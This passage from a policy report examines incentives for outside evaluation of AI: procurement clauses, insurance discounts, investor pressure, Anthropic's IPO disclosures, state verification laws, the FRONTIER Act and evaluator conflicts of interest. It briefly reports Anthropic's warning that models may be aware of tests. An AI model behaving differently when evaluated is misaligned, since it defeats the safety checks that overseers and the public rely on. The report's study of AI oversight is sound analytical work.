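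Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's March draft directly after this "very public breakup". The draft would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and stopped systems from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies. The Coalition for Government Procurement worried that these policies might include the safeguards that keep models from explaining how to build weapons. GSA removed both provisions in June and limited the licence to the purposes in each contract. Contractors may struggle to enforce that limit because the June draft gave them no clear right to check government data for how agencies were using a model. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA, in comments on that draft, to give contractors a limited right to audit this use.

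### How much the government's money can buy

The federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, but its known direct contracts with the leading AI developers are small relative to their revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been only 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate of $14 billion the company reported in February 2026. GSA's deals brought in even less, since OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed in August 2025 to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal $1, presumably to win users who would pay more later.

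These figures leave out money that reaches developers through cloud companies and other contractors, so the federal share is higher. They also leave out the government's influence over other customers. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, for example, threatened its sales to defence contractors as well as to the Pentagon. But such pressure is a poorly targeted way to obtain a testing interface.

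A small federal share of sales can justify building a testing interface but not running a much more expensive model. Suppose a developer has sales of $20 billion a year, 1% of them federal. Like the hypothetical developer in the discussion of readable reasoning, it spends 40 cents of every dollar of sales on computation and keeps 60. Its federal business earns $120 million a year, so it would gladly spend $5 million a year on a testing interface to keep that business. But if a more readable model needed 30% more computation, running it for every customer would cost an extra $2.4 billion a year, twenty times what the federal business earns. The federal share would have to exceed 20% before the developer would rather do this than lose the government as a customer.

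The developer could instead run the readable model only for federal users, which would cost $24 million a year. This would still leave it $96 million, so it would agree if the government insisted, but GSA has asked only for a summary of recorded steps. Other customers would also not benefit from a separate federal version unless the developer chose to sell it to them.

Smaller vendors depend much more on federal money. The company that sells the benefits chatbot might earn most of its income from agencies, and would build almost any log or interface that a contract required. But it rents its model from a developer, and cannot make the model's reasoning easier to read or keep the model unchanged for a year. The developer could do both, but has less incentive to because the federal government provides perhaps one or two per cent of its sales.

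## Insurers and investors as sources of pressure

A federal contract clause covers only what the government buys, but insurers could influence other buyers, since hospitals, banks and employers commonly carry liability insurance. If insurers charged them less for using AI products that outsiders had tested, thousands of customers could ask the same developer for outside testing. Investors could also press developers for it, since they fund much of the computing behind new models and lose money if a serious failure ruins the company.

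### How a discount could pay for an evaluation

In the hiring example, software that wrongly turned away older applicants cost those applicants 30 per licence and the employer only 2. A successful lawsuit would shift much of the applicants' loss to the employer. Most terms for generative AI disclaim warranties and cap damages, so the employer could seldom recover the money from the vendor and would want insurance. The insurer has to price the risk or exclude it. If an independent evaluation convinces the insurer that a product rarely discriminates, the insurer can lower the premium, which gives the employer a reason to prefer products that evaluators can test.

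Suppose a discrimination claim costs $1 million. The insurer believes that half of all ranking products have a 1% chance of a claim each year and the other half a 3% chance, but it cannot tell which are which. Its expected loss is $20,000 per customer. It adds 25% for costs and profit, and another $5,000 because it does not trust its estimate, so the premium is $30,000. If an evaluation shows that a product belongs to the safer half, the expected loss falls to $10,000. The insurer drops the $5,000 uncertainty charge and sets the premium at $12,500, a discount of $17,500.

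The evaluation costs $200,000 a year, including retests after updates. No single employer would pay that to save $17,500. But the vendor can raise its price by up to $17,500 for each insured customer, so 12 such customers would cover the cost. If the vendor leaves customers half of the saving to give them a reason to switch, it needs 23 customers.

| Discount for an evaluated product | Customers needed if a claim costs $1 million | Customers needed if a claim costs $100,000 |
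|---|---|---|
| Full discount ($17,500 or $1,750) | 12 | 115 |
| A tenth of the premium ($3,000 or $300) | 67 | 667 |
| No discount | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Discounts therefore work best for products that can cause expensive claims and have many insured users. An insurer could also refuse to cover untested products. Customers who insist on having cover would then reject those products, like the buyers in the earlier model who refused unevaluated software.

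### What insurers offered in late 2026

Most business insurance still offers no such discount. Wahl (2026) explains in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that most policies are "silent" on AI, neither including nor excluding it by name. A company with a silent policy may be covered for its chatbot's mistakes, but it pays the same premium whether or not anyone has tested the chatbot. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would gain if general insurers stopped covering AI by default.

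In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims involving generative AI. The broadest form excludes any claim arising from the output of generative AI, from defamation to bodily injury. This makes AI vendors' customers more anxious about liability, but it doesn't benefit a vendor whose product is easy to test, because the exclusion applies equally to tested and untested products. The vendor gains only if its customers can use the test results to get cover elsewhere.

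A few companies sell insurance for AI. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI products since 2018, and Vouch began insuring AI start-ups in 2024, according to WTW's *Unveiling the quasi-regulatory landscape* (2025). Armilla sells warranties on a model's performance after examining its training data, how the vendor tested it and how customers will use it. Vendors answered much the same questions poorly on the GovAI FactSheet, but Armilla could refuse a warranty to a vendor that leaves them blank.

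The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has tied insurance to testing most closely. It has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". To be certified, a company must put its agent through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, while an outside auditor collects evidence about the company's controls. The audit firm Schellman was the first auditor authorised to do this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in a public registry, says the agent faces new attacks every quarter. That is much better than Ontario's single test of AI scribes, though a vendor can update its model several times in a quarter.

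ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support, earned the certificate and then obtained insurance for what those agents do for its customers, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* reports that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million from invented answers, leaked data and intellectual property infringement. Customers have built more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' software, each with its own instructions and data. Even 5,000 simulations cannot cover every set-up, so the policy also insures some that nobody has tested.

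AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a critic of the scheme, cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with bond issuers paying for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself, but a weaker one if other insurers carry most of the risk. ElevenLabs said that its certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to provide the cover. AIUC also faces no claims from a company that buys the certificate without the insurance.

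The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has less of this problem because insurers pay for its crash tests and carmakers do not choose the tester. The Institute for Law & AI cites crash ratings, brick houses in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and standards for electrical equipment as cases where insurers made a technology safer. It says insurers' work on car safety contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the highway institute did not publish its first frontal ratings until 1995, so those ratings can explain very little of that fall.

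### Why insurers struggle to price AI

Insurance discounts have changed behaviour where insurers understood the risk. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of American commercial buildings who fitted new roofs after insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone areas. Insurers can inspect a roof and use decades of storm claims to estimate how much a better one would reduce losses.

AI insurers have few comparable records. The Institute for Law & AI expects insurers to find it fairly easy to collect data on self-driving car crashes, but much harder for chatbots that quote wrong prices or agents that order unwanted supplies, because these failures are more varied and harder to observe. Claims also accumulate slowly. Suppose an insurer covers 100 employers that use the same ranking software. If each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer has a 74% chance of seeing at most one claim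 that year. If each has a 3% chance, the insurer still has a 19% chance of seeing at most one. A first year with so few claims is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe, and by the time the insurer has several years of data, the vendor will have replaced the models that the data cover.

In cyber insurance, specialist firms can scan a company from outside for open ports and malware infections. No similar scan exists for AI, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Testing a public chatbot might show whether it resists malicious instructions, but not what an agent has authority to do or who has to approve its decisions. For that, the insurer needs internal information, which customers are reluctant to provide because the insurer might later use it to dispute a claim. A vendor could instead have an independent evaluator examine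 the system and give the insurer only the findings. Cyber insurers started checking what applicants told them only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), argued in June 2026 that insurers cannot meaningfully price a model that nobody can independently evaluate. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports the broker's view that insurers without access may charge everyone extra for uncertainty. Ordinary benchmarks are little help because they measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers want to know how often it fails, how it fails, and whether it will fail for many customers at once.

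Simultaneous failures are a serious problem for insurers. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. But if all the customers rely on one model that has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the model fails. Its average payment is the same, but it needs far more capital. In November 2025 an outage at one large technology provider caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses. A vendor can test its product thoroughly and still earn little premium discount if thousands of other insured products run on the same model.

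Some possible losses are too large to insure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning, in its share prospectus, that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer has little financial reason to care about harm beyond its policy limit. Suppose a developer has $50 million of cover, and an evaluation would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society's expected loss falls by $5 million a year, but the insurer's falls by only $25,000, and it will base its discount on the smaller figure.

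Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds might eventually cover some larger losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would spread the cost of a disaster among more people, and investors might demand evaluations before buying them. But somebody has to define in advance which event triggers the payment, and the payment may not match the actual losses.

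### Why so few buyers ask for assurance

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* in March 2026. The report attributes demand for outside checks to regulation, liability and market expectations, none of which yet creates enough demand. Wahl's summary of the report gives five reasons for this. Many organisations do not know what could go wrong with their AI, and others do not know that they can hire someone to check it. Some are waiting for regulators in different places to settle their rules. Developers worry about exposing secrets to assessors, and many already have their own testers.

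For a developer, in-house testing is the hardest of these to argue against, because its own staff know the system best and already have access. An outside evaluation is worth paying for only if someone else, such as a customer who will not rely on the developer's word, gives it more weight than in-house tests.

A customer can help an evaluator get access to a system, for example if a bank makes access a condition of a large order. Small buyers would have trouble securing such terms alone, as federal contractors found when they dealt with the large developers. Partnership on AI expects growing demand from buyers and the public to encourage developers to open their systems, but says governments may have to intervene more directly.

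Partnership on AI does not think insurance is ready to increase demand for independent evaluations. Insurers' discounts for reliable evaluations would help pay for more of them, but insurers need reliable evaluations to calculate the discounts. Until evaluators agree on methods and have a record of predicting failures, an insurer has little basis for choosing between a discount of $3,000 and one of $17,500. Partnership on AI also expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, so it would not cover harms for which nobody can sue.

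Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees at a workshop in Glasgow named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt doesn't say how many people answered that question, but 76 answered another about which policies would raise demand. Of those, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through public registers and incident reports, a difference of about four people. Promoting insurance and giving legal protection to systems that had passed an outside check were both less popular. The workshop was about assurance, and people who sell assurance benefit from higher demand. The answers show the views of a small group of specialists and don't measure how buyers in general behave.

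Assurers at the summit also said that customers request post-deployment monitoring less than any other service. Insurers need the information this monitoring provides, since they pay for failures that happen in use.

### What investors could reward

Tomei and colleagues argue that investors would direct money towards safer AI companies if they could see the risks. In symbols, their risk-adjusted value of an investment is

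RAV = E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much it varies and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes variation. Standardised disclosures and outside audits would give investors better estimates of σ. Companies that reduced their risks could then attract money more cheaply.

Suppose investors value a company at its expected return minus λ times the standard deviation of that return, where a higher λ means a stronger aversion to risk. One AI company has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A rival pays for regular outside testing, which lowers its expected return to 11% but catches enough failures to cut the standard deviation to 12 points. An investor with a λ of 0.25 values the first company at 7 and the rival at 8, while an investor with a λ of 0.05 values them at 11 and 10.4. Investors prefer the rival only if their λ is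 above 0.125.

Tomei and colleagues observe that when investors are excited about AI, λ is low and investors may also underestimate σ. The reward for testing is therefore likely to be smallest during a boom, when developers are raising the most money.

Even cautious investors consider only part of the damage a company could cause, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A disaster that costs the public a hundred times the company's value is financially no worse for them than an ordinary bankruptcy.

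### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 let the public buy shares in a leading AI developer that had written at length about the limits of its own testing. A draft prospectus devoted roughly 80 of its 261 main pages to risks. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote its admission that models may be aware of tests, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also warned that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and CBS News reports that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

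According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. It treated other measures to slow development as steps the whole industry would have to take together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, already had sections on selecting external reviewers and giving them access, so at least part of this openness predates the public prospectus.

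Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. An outside evaluation that delayed a release by two months would therefore take up much of the period when a new model earns the most.

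On 10 November, Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78, which would value the company at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion.

Even strong demand at that price is weak evidence of how investors value outside evaluation, because they were buying the whole company. Its revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, which would attract investors whatever it said about testing. Some may have thought that embedded evaluators made the company safer, others may have seen them as a tolerable expense, and many probably never thought about them. Five months earlier, SpaceX had raised a record $75 billion in its own offering, even though it owns xAI, which shared last place in the Foundation Model Transparency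 Index. The comparison is loose because SpaceX has other businesses, but xAI's low transparency evidently did not prevent the sale.

Even a large effect of evaluation would be hard to detect in the share price. If investors thought that giving outsiders access made Anthropic worth 0.5% more, that would add about $5 billion, surely far more than the access costs. But Yeni Şafak reports that the company's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October as its growth slowed, a change a hundred times as large. A better test would compare how the share prices of several listed AI developers moved, relative to the market, when they unexpectedly granted or withdrew access.

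Public shareholders who want more evaluation have few ways to insist on it. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Shareholders can sell their shares, but that puts little immediate pressure on a company that had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. They may gain more influence later, because Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and may need to raise money again. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research says that misbehaving models could affect whether AI companies can grow. If customers began to leave after such failures, shareholders would have a direct financial reason to ask for independent tests.

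Large business partners are better placed to ask for information in private. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those due to buy $26 billion of shares in a separate sale. But Google also expects $111 billion from Anthropic for cloud computing. It therefore profits when Anthropic trains and sells more models, and could lose money as a supplier if an evaluation delayed a release.

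## Laws on independent verification, and who pays the evaluator

Insurers and investors have so far given AI developers little reason to pay for outside checks. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), the public has no independent way to tell a leading AI company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Several American states have passed laws that could help. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California and Connecticut let companies decide whether to be checked, and offer some help in court to those that are. All three states rely on private evaluators, and a company will usually choose and pay its own.

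### Three state laws and a federal bill

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. No company has to hire one. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, the company's audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, developers could have earned a shield from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm, by meeting the standards of an accredited private organisation, as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

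Connecticut will run a pilot with at most five independent verification organizations (IVOs) from July 2027 to June 2030. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), each applicant must name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose ways to measure them. A company whose model passes can use that as evidence when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. The company can't use the evidence against the Attorney General, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

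A rejected job applicant who sues over discrimination usually claims lost pay, not injury or damage, so the vendor of the software that ranked the applicants would probably gain nothing from a Connecticut certificate. California's wording covers any harm and might help the vendor a little.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 2028 these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their internal controls and their compliance with the act. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer make them read on its premises and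 restrict note-taking. Under that version, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, so the audit could encourage developers to promise less. A developer that promised two weeks of outside testing for every model and once managed only nine days would have to explain the deviation, while a rival that promised "appropriate" testing would not.

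The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, addresses this weakness for the largest developers. They would have to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate and to report at least every six months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines adequate as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is hard to measure.

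| | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, the large ones | Yes, the largest |
| What does the evaluator judge? | An AI system's risks | Whether a model meets risk targets in a state-approved programme | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | Whether safeguards are adequate |
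| What does a developer gain? | An audit counts as relevant in lawsuits over harm | Evidence for some injury and damage lawsuits | It obeys the law | It obeys the law |
| Who pays the evaluator? | The developer may, but not by result | The act has no rule | The developer, but not by result | The developer hires it |

One clause in the federal bill rewards developers for making systems easier to evaluate more directly than anything in the state laws. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) requires the independent verification organization (IVO) to describe any material limit on its access or information, and the developer to publish the report with limited redactions. A bank that read in the report that the IVO had been unable to examine a model's reasoning could then ask the developer for an explanation.

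The bill may never become law. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, and its sponsors aimed that clause at laws like Illinois's. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws, but no new bill text had appeared by the 26th, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

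Under the European Union's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models should include outside evaluators in their assessments of those models. The EU's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A score could capture differences that a ban on conflicts of interest misses. For example, an evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one developer is more dependent on that developer than one that gets 5%.

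### What help in court is worth

Suppose the vendor of a pharmacy chatbot expects one lawsuit a year over a dangerous dose, with $2 million at stake. It has a 40% chance of losing without a certificate and a 30% chance with one, so the certificate is worth $200,000 a year. Verification costs $300,000 if the chatbot keeps no logs and testers have to type every question by hand, so the vendor doesn't buy it. If the vendor adds logs and a testing account, verification costs $150,000. That is $50,000 less than the certificate is worth, so the vendor would pay up to $50,000 a year for those features.

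A stronger legal benefit would increase this amount, but only up to a point. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, has proposed a "rebuttable presumption of a heightened standard of care", according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. A court would presume that a verified company had been especially careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. If this cut the vendor's chance of losing to 20%, the certificate would be worth $400,000. The vendor would then buy verification even for the version that is hard to test, so it would pay at most $150,000 for the logs and testing account, because that is all they would save. A still larger legal benefit would lead more vendors to buy verification but would not make this one spend more on evaluable design.

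Neither California nor Connecticut specifies how much weight courts should give an audit. If a certificate lowered the chance of losing by only two percentage points, it would be worth $40,000 and the vendor would skip it. American courts can often already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so the new laws may add little to what a careful company could argue without them. Lawsuits are also slow, and Connecticut's pilot might end before judges have decided enough cases for vendors to learn what a certificate is worth.

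An audit can hurt a company too. If the auditor finds a serious fault and the company is slow to fix it, an injured person's lawyer will want that report. A company that fears this may prefer not to be audited, like a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

### When a certificate replaces care

A broad liability shield would create much more demand for verification, but could make products more dangerous. Suppose a precaution costs the chatbot's vendor $3 million a year and cuts the expected annual harm from $10 million to $4 million. If courts make the vendor pay for all the harm it causes, it takes the precaution, spending $3 million to save $6 million. But if the vendor gets complete immunity for passing a check that doesn't cover this precaution, it passes the check, drops the precaution and saves $3 million, while the expected harm rises by $6 million.

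A smaller benefit doesn't have to do this damage. If the certificate cuts the vendor's expected payments by 30%, the precaution still saves the vendor $4.2 million and is still worthwhile. The vendor drops the precaution only if the certificate removes more than half of its liability. A thorough check would also solve the problem, because a vendor that needs the precaution to pass will keep it even with full immunity. Lawmakers can therefore safely offer more protection for a more thorough check. Connecticut follows this principle by limiting the evidence to the harms that the IVO examined. It also requires IVOs to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, so that a company can't keep using an old certificate for a new product. Ontario's list of AI scribes lacked this safeguard.

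The case against shields depends on courts making companies pay for the harm they cause. If injured people recover only 40% of their losses, the precaution saves the vendor just $2.4 million, so the vendor has already dropped it. A shield would then not make the vendor any less careful, and even a modest check might improve the product, but injured people would lose the compensation they do get.

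Lawmakers can also protect evaluators from liability. A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given IVOs their own protection, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A small evaluator may need this before it agrees to assess a model that could cause a billion dollars of damage, but it would also have less to lose from a careless assessment.

### Why it matters who hires the evaluator

LawAI argues that IVO schemes have a design flaw, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. California and Illinois forbid payments that depend on the result. This stops the crudest form of influence, but a developer can still hire a different evaluator the following year.

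An evaluator can have a financial reason to pass a bad model even if its payments don't depend on the result. For example, an evaluator might earn a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and could keep the contract for five more years. If failing the developer's new model carries a 60% chance of being replaced, honesty costs the evaluator an average of $1.5 million. If passing a bad model carries a 5% chance of being caught and losing a licence worth $20 million, leniency costs an average of $1 million and is therefore cheaper.

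This pressure is stronger when an evaluator has few customers. An accountant with 200 clients can lose one without much harm. Only a handful of companies have both the $5 billion in revenue and the $10 billion in AI spending that would put them in the federal bill's top tier, so an IVO that specialised in them might depend on two or three clients.

Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave their highest ratings to many mortgage bonds that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The incentive to please customers was probably only part of the cause, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An evaluator of AI systems could likewise be too lenient with its customers or underestimate a risk, and outsiders would find it hard to tell from its report which had happened.

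Vendors also paid the certifiers who missed eClinicalWorks's alleged shortcut, though the predictable test is enough to explain that failure.

### Assignment, pooled fees and inspection

If a public body assigned evaluators to developers, a developer could not replace an evaluator that gave it a failing result. The evaluator in the example would then lose nothing by being honest, and would still risk its licence by being lenient.

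But having a public body assign evaluators has drawbacks. Few organisations can evaluate a leading model, and one that is assigned a different developer each year has to learn a new system each time. Developers would have to trust an evaluator they don't know with their secrets. The public body might also choose evaluators for political reasons. Contractors already feared this when the federal government proposed testing chatbots for ideology. The public body could reduce some of these problems by offering each developer a choice of two or three evaluators for a fixed term of several years.

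Under pooled fees, every developer would pay into a common fund, which would pay evaluators at a standard rate, so an evaluator's income would not come from any one developer. This does little unless someone other than the developer also chooses the evaluator. If developers can still choose, an evaluator that fails a developer is as likely to lose the next year's fee as it would be if the developer paid it directly.

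A fund could also weaken the incentive to make systems easy to evaluate. A developer that halves the time needed to test its model would save money if it paid the evaluator directly, but with a common fund most of the saving would go to its competitors. The fund could fix this by billing each developer for the hours spent testing its system.

A third approach lets developers choose their evaluators and has the government inspect the evaluators' work. The United States did this for company accounts after the Enron scandal, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. In the example, leniency stops being profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 7.5%. If an agency repeated one assessment in ten and always recognised a lenient pass, the chance of exposure would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and leniency would cost the evaluator an average of $2.9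 million.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Congress's audit office, the GAO, would report annually on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry. Connecticut can revoke an IVO's approval if its methods were materially deficient and a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. But with at most five approved IVOs, the state may hesitate to remove one that several companies rely on.

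LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

### Paying evaluators to keep looking

An evaluator can also fail through lack of effort. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must use a private evaluator and the government offers evaluators extra pay. Each evaluator chooses to do either thorough or cheap evaluations. Before any government payment, a thorough evaluator loses 1 unit and a cheap one breaks even. A thorough evaluator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a cheap one never does.

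The model has 50 evaluators and 50 companies. Companies see which kind of evaluator they have before they decide how to behave. Some always behave safely, some never do, and some do only when their evaluator is thorough. Evaluators and companies occasionally try a new strategy at random, and otherwise tend to copy whoever is doing better.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying evaluators. With a "bounty", the government pays an evaluator only for catching an unsafe company. With a "vigilant" payment, the government pays every evaluator but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, evaluators earn the following:

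| What companies do | Bounty: thorough evaluator | Bounty: cheap evaluator | Vigilant: thorough evaluator | Vigilant: cheap evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty scheme fails with the companies in the last row. When an evaluator becomes thorough, they start to behave safely, as the government wanted. The evaluator then has no violations to catch and loses 1 unit, so it goes back to being cheap and the companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 3 units, a thorough evaluator would earn 0.8 from companies that were always unsafe, but it would still lose 1 once companies reacted to it by behaving safely.

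The vigilant payment rewards the evaluator for deterring companies. If both face the same companies, a thorough evaluator keeps its payment and earns 0.2 units, while a cheap one has to return the payment and earns nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 unit here.

The scheme still doesn't make every evaluator thorough. If companies have become safe out of habit, a cheap evaluator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2, so evaluators become complacent, and unsafe companies can return. If all companies start out unsafe, a thorough evaluator misses too many of them to keep its payment very often, and it loses 0.57. A payment above about 2.8 units would make thoroughness worthwhile even then. However, Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments would also encourage heavy checking when the risks are low, which would slow companies down for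 little benefit.

Their result depends on the government discovering every violation an evaluator misses. If it discovers only one in four, a less thorough evaluator keeps three quarters of its payment on average, and being thorough pays only if the payment exceeds 4 units, four times the extra cost of a thorough evaluation. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risks, because a developer might cut corners for years before anything visibly went wrong. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own capacity to monitor AI companies, so private evaluators could not replace it entirely.

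The FRONTIER Act's licensing rule resembles the vigilant payment. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to look for problems. It could also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder for readers to spot.

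### The case for competing verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators. As LawAI summarises the argument, legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and the rules they write in advance soon become outdated. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition pushes them to improve their methods. Ontario's outdated test of AI scribes supports the claim that rules don't keep up with the technology.

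Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It expects market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance to attract companies to the voluntary part (*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act on the day the bill was introduced because it sets one public standard, lets licensed verifiers compete on how to test for it, and lets the government revoke their licences (Fathom, 2026). King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law.

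Critics reply that competition improves whatever the customer wants, and a developer that needs a certificate only to satisfy the law will want one that is quick, cheap and easy to get. Competition helps only if someone rewards stricter verifiers, as a bank might by accepting certificates from two IVOs but not a third. A revocable licence can prevent the worst leniency, but it depends on an attentive government office. The title of one critique, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, suggests that the bill may not provide one.

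Some legislators would rather have the government do the testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer says that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November 2026 he introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The agency would not depend on developers for income, but its reviews would cover cyberattacks and biological, chemical and radiological weapons, so a hospital could not use them to find out whether a model invents blood tests.

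NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected to Illinois's law because the auditors and auditing standards it relies on do not yet exist. Accountants have worked out over generations what a financial audit involves, but there is no such agreement on how to audit a frontier model. However, few people will start an audit firm unless they expect customers, and requiring audits from a fixed date in 2028 guarantees some. The danger is that the first firms will write the standards while competing for business from the few developers that can hire them.

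## Outside evaluators at the leading AI companies

Illinois will not require large AI developers to hire auditors until 2028. Until then, the leading companies mostly decide who examines their models, for how long, and what the public hears about it. In 2026 they gave a few evaluators much more access than before, though most evaluators get far less than those few. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

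### What evaluators receive

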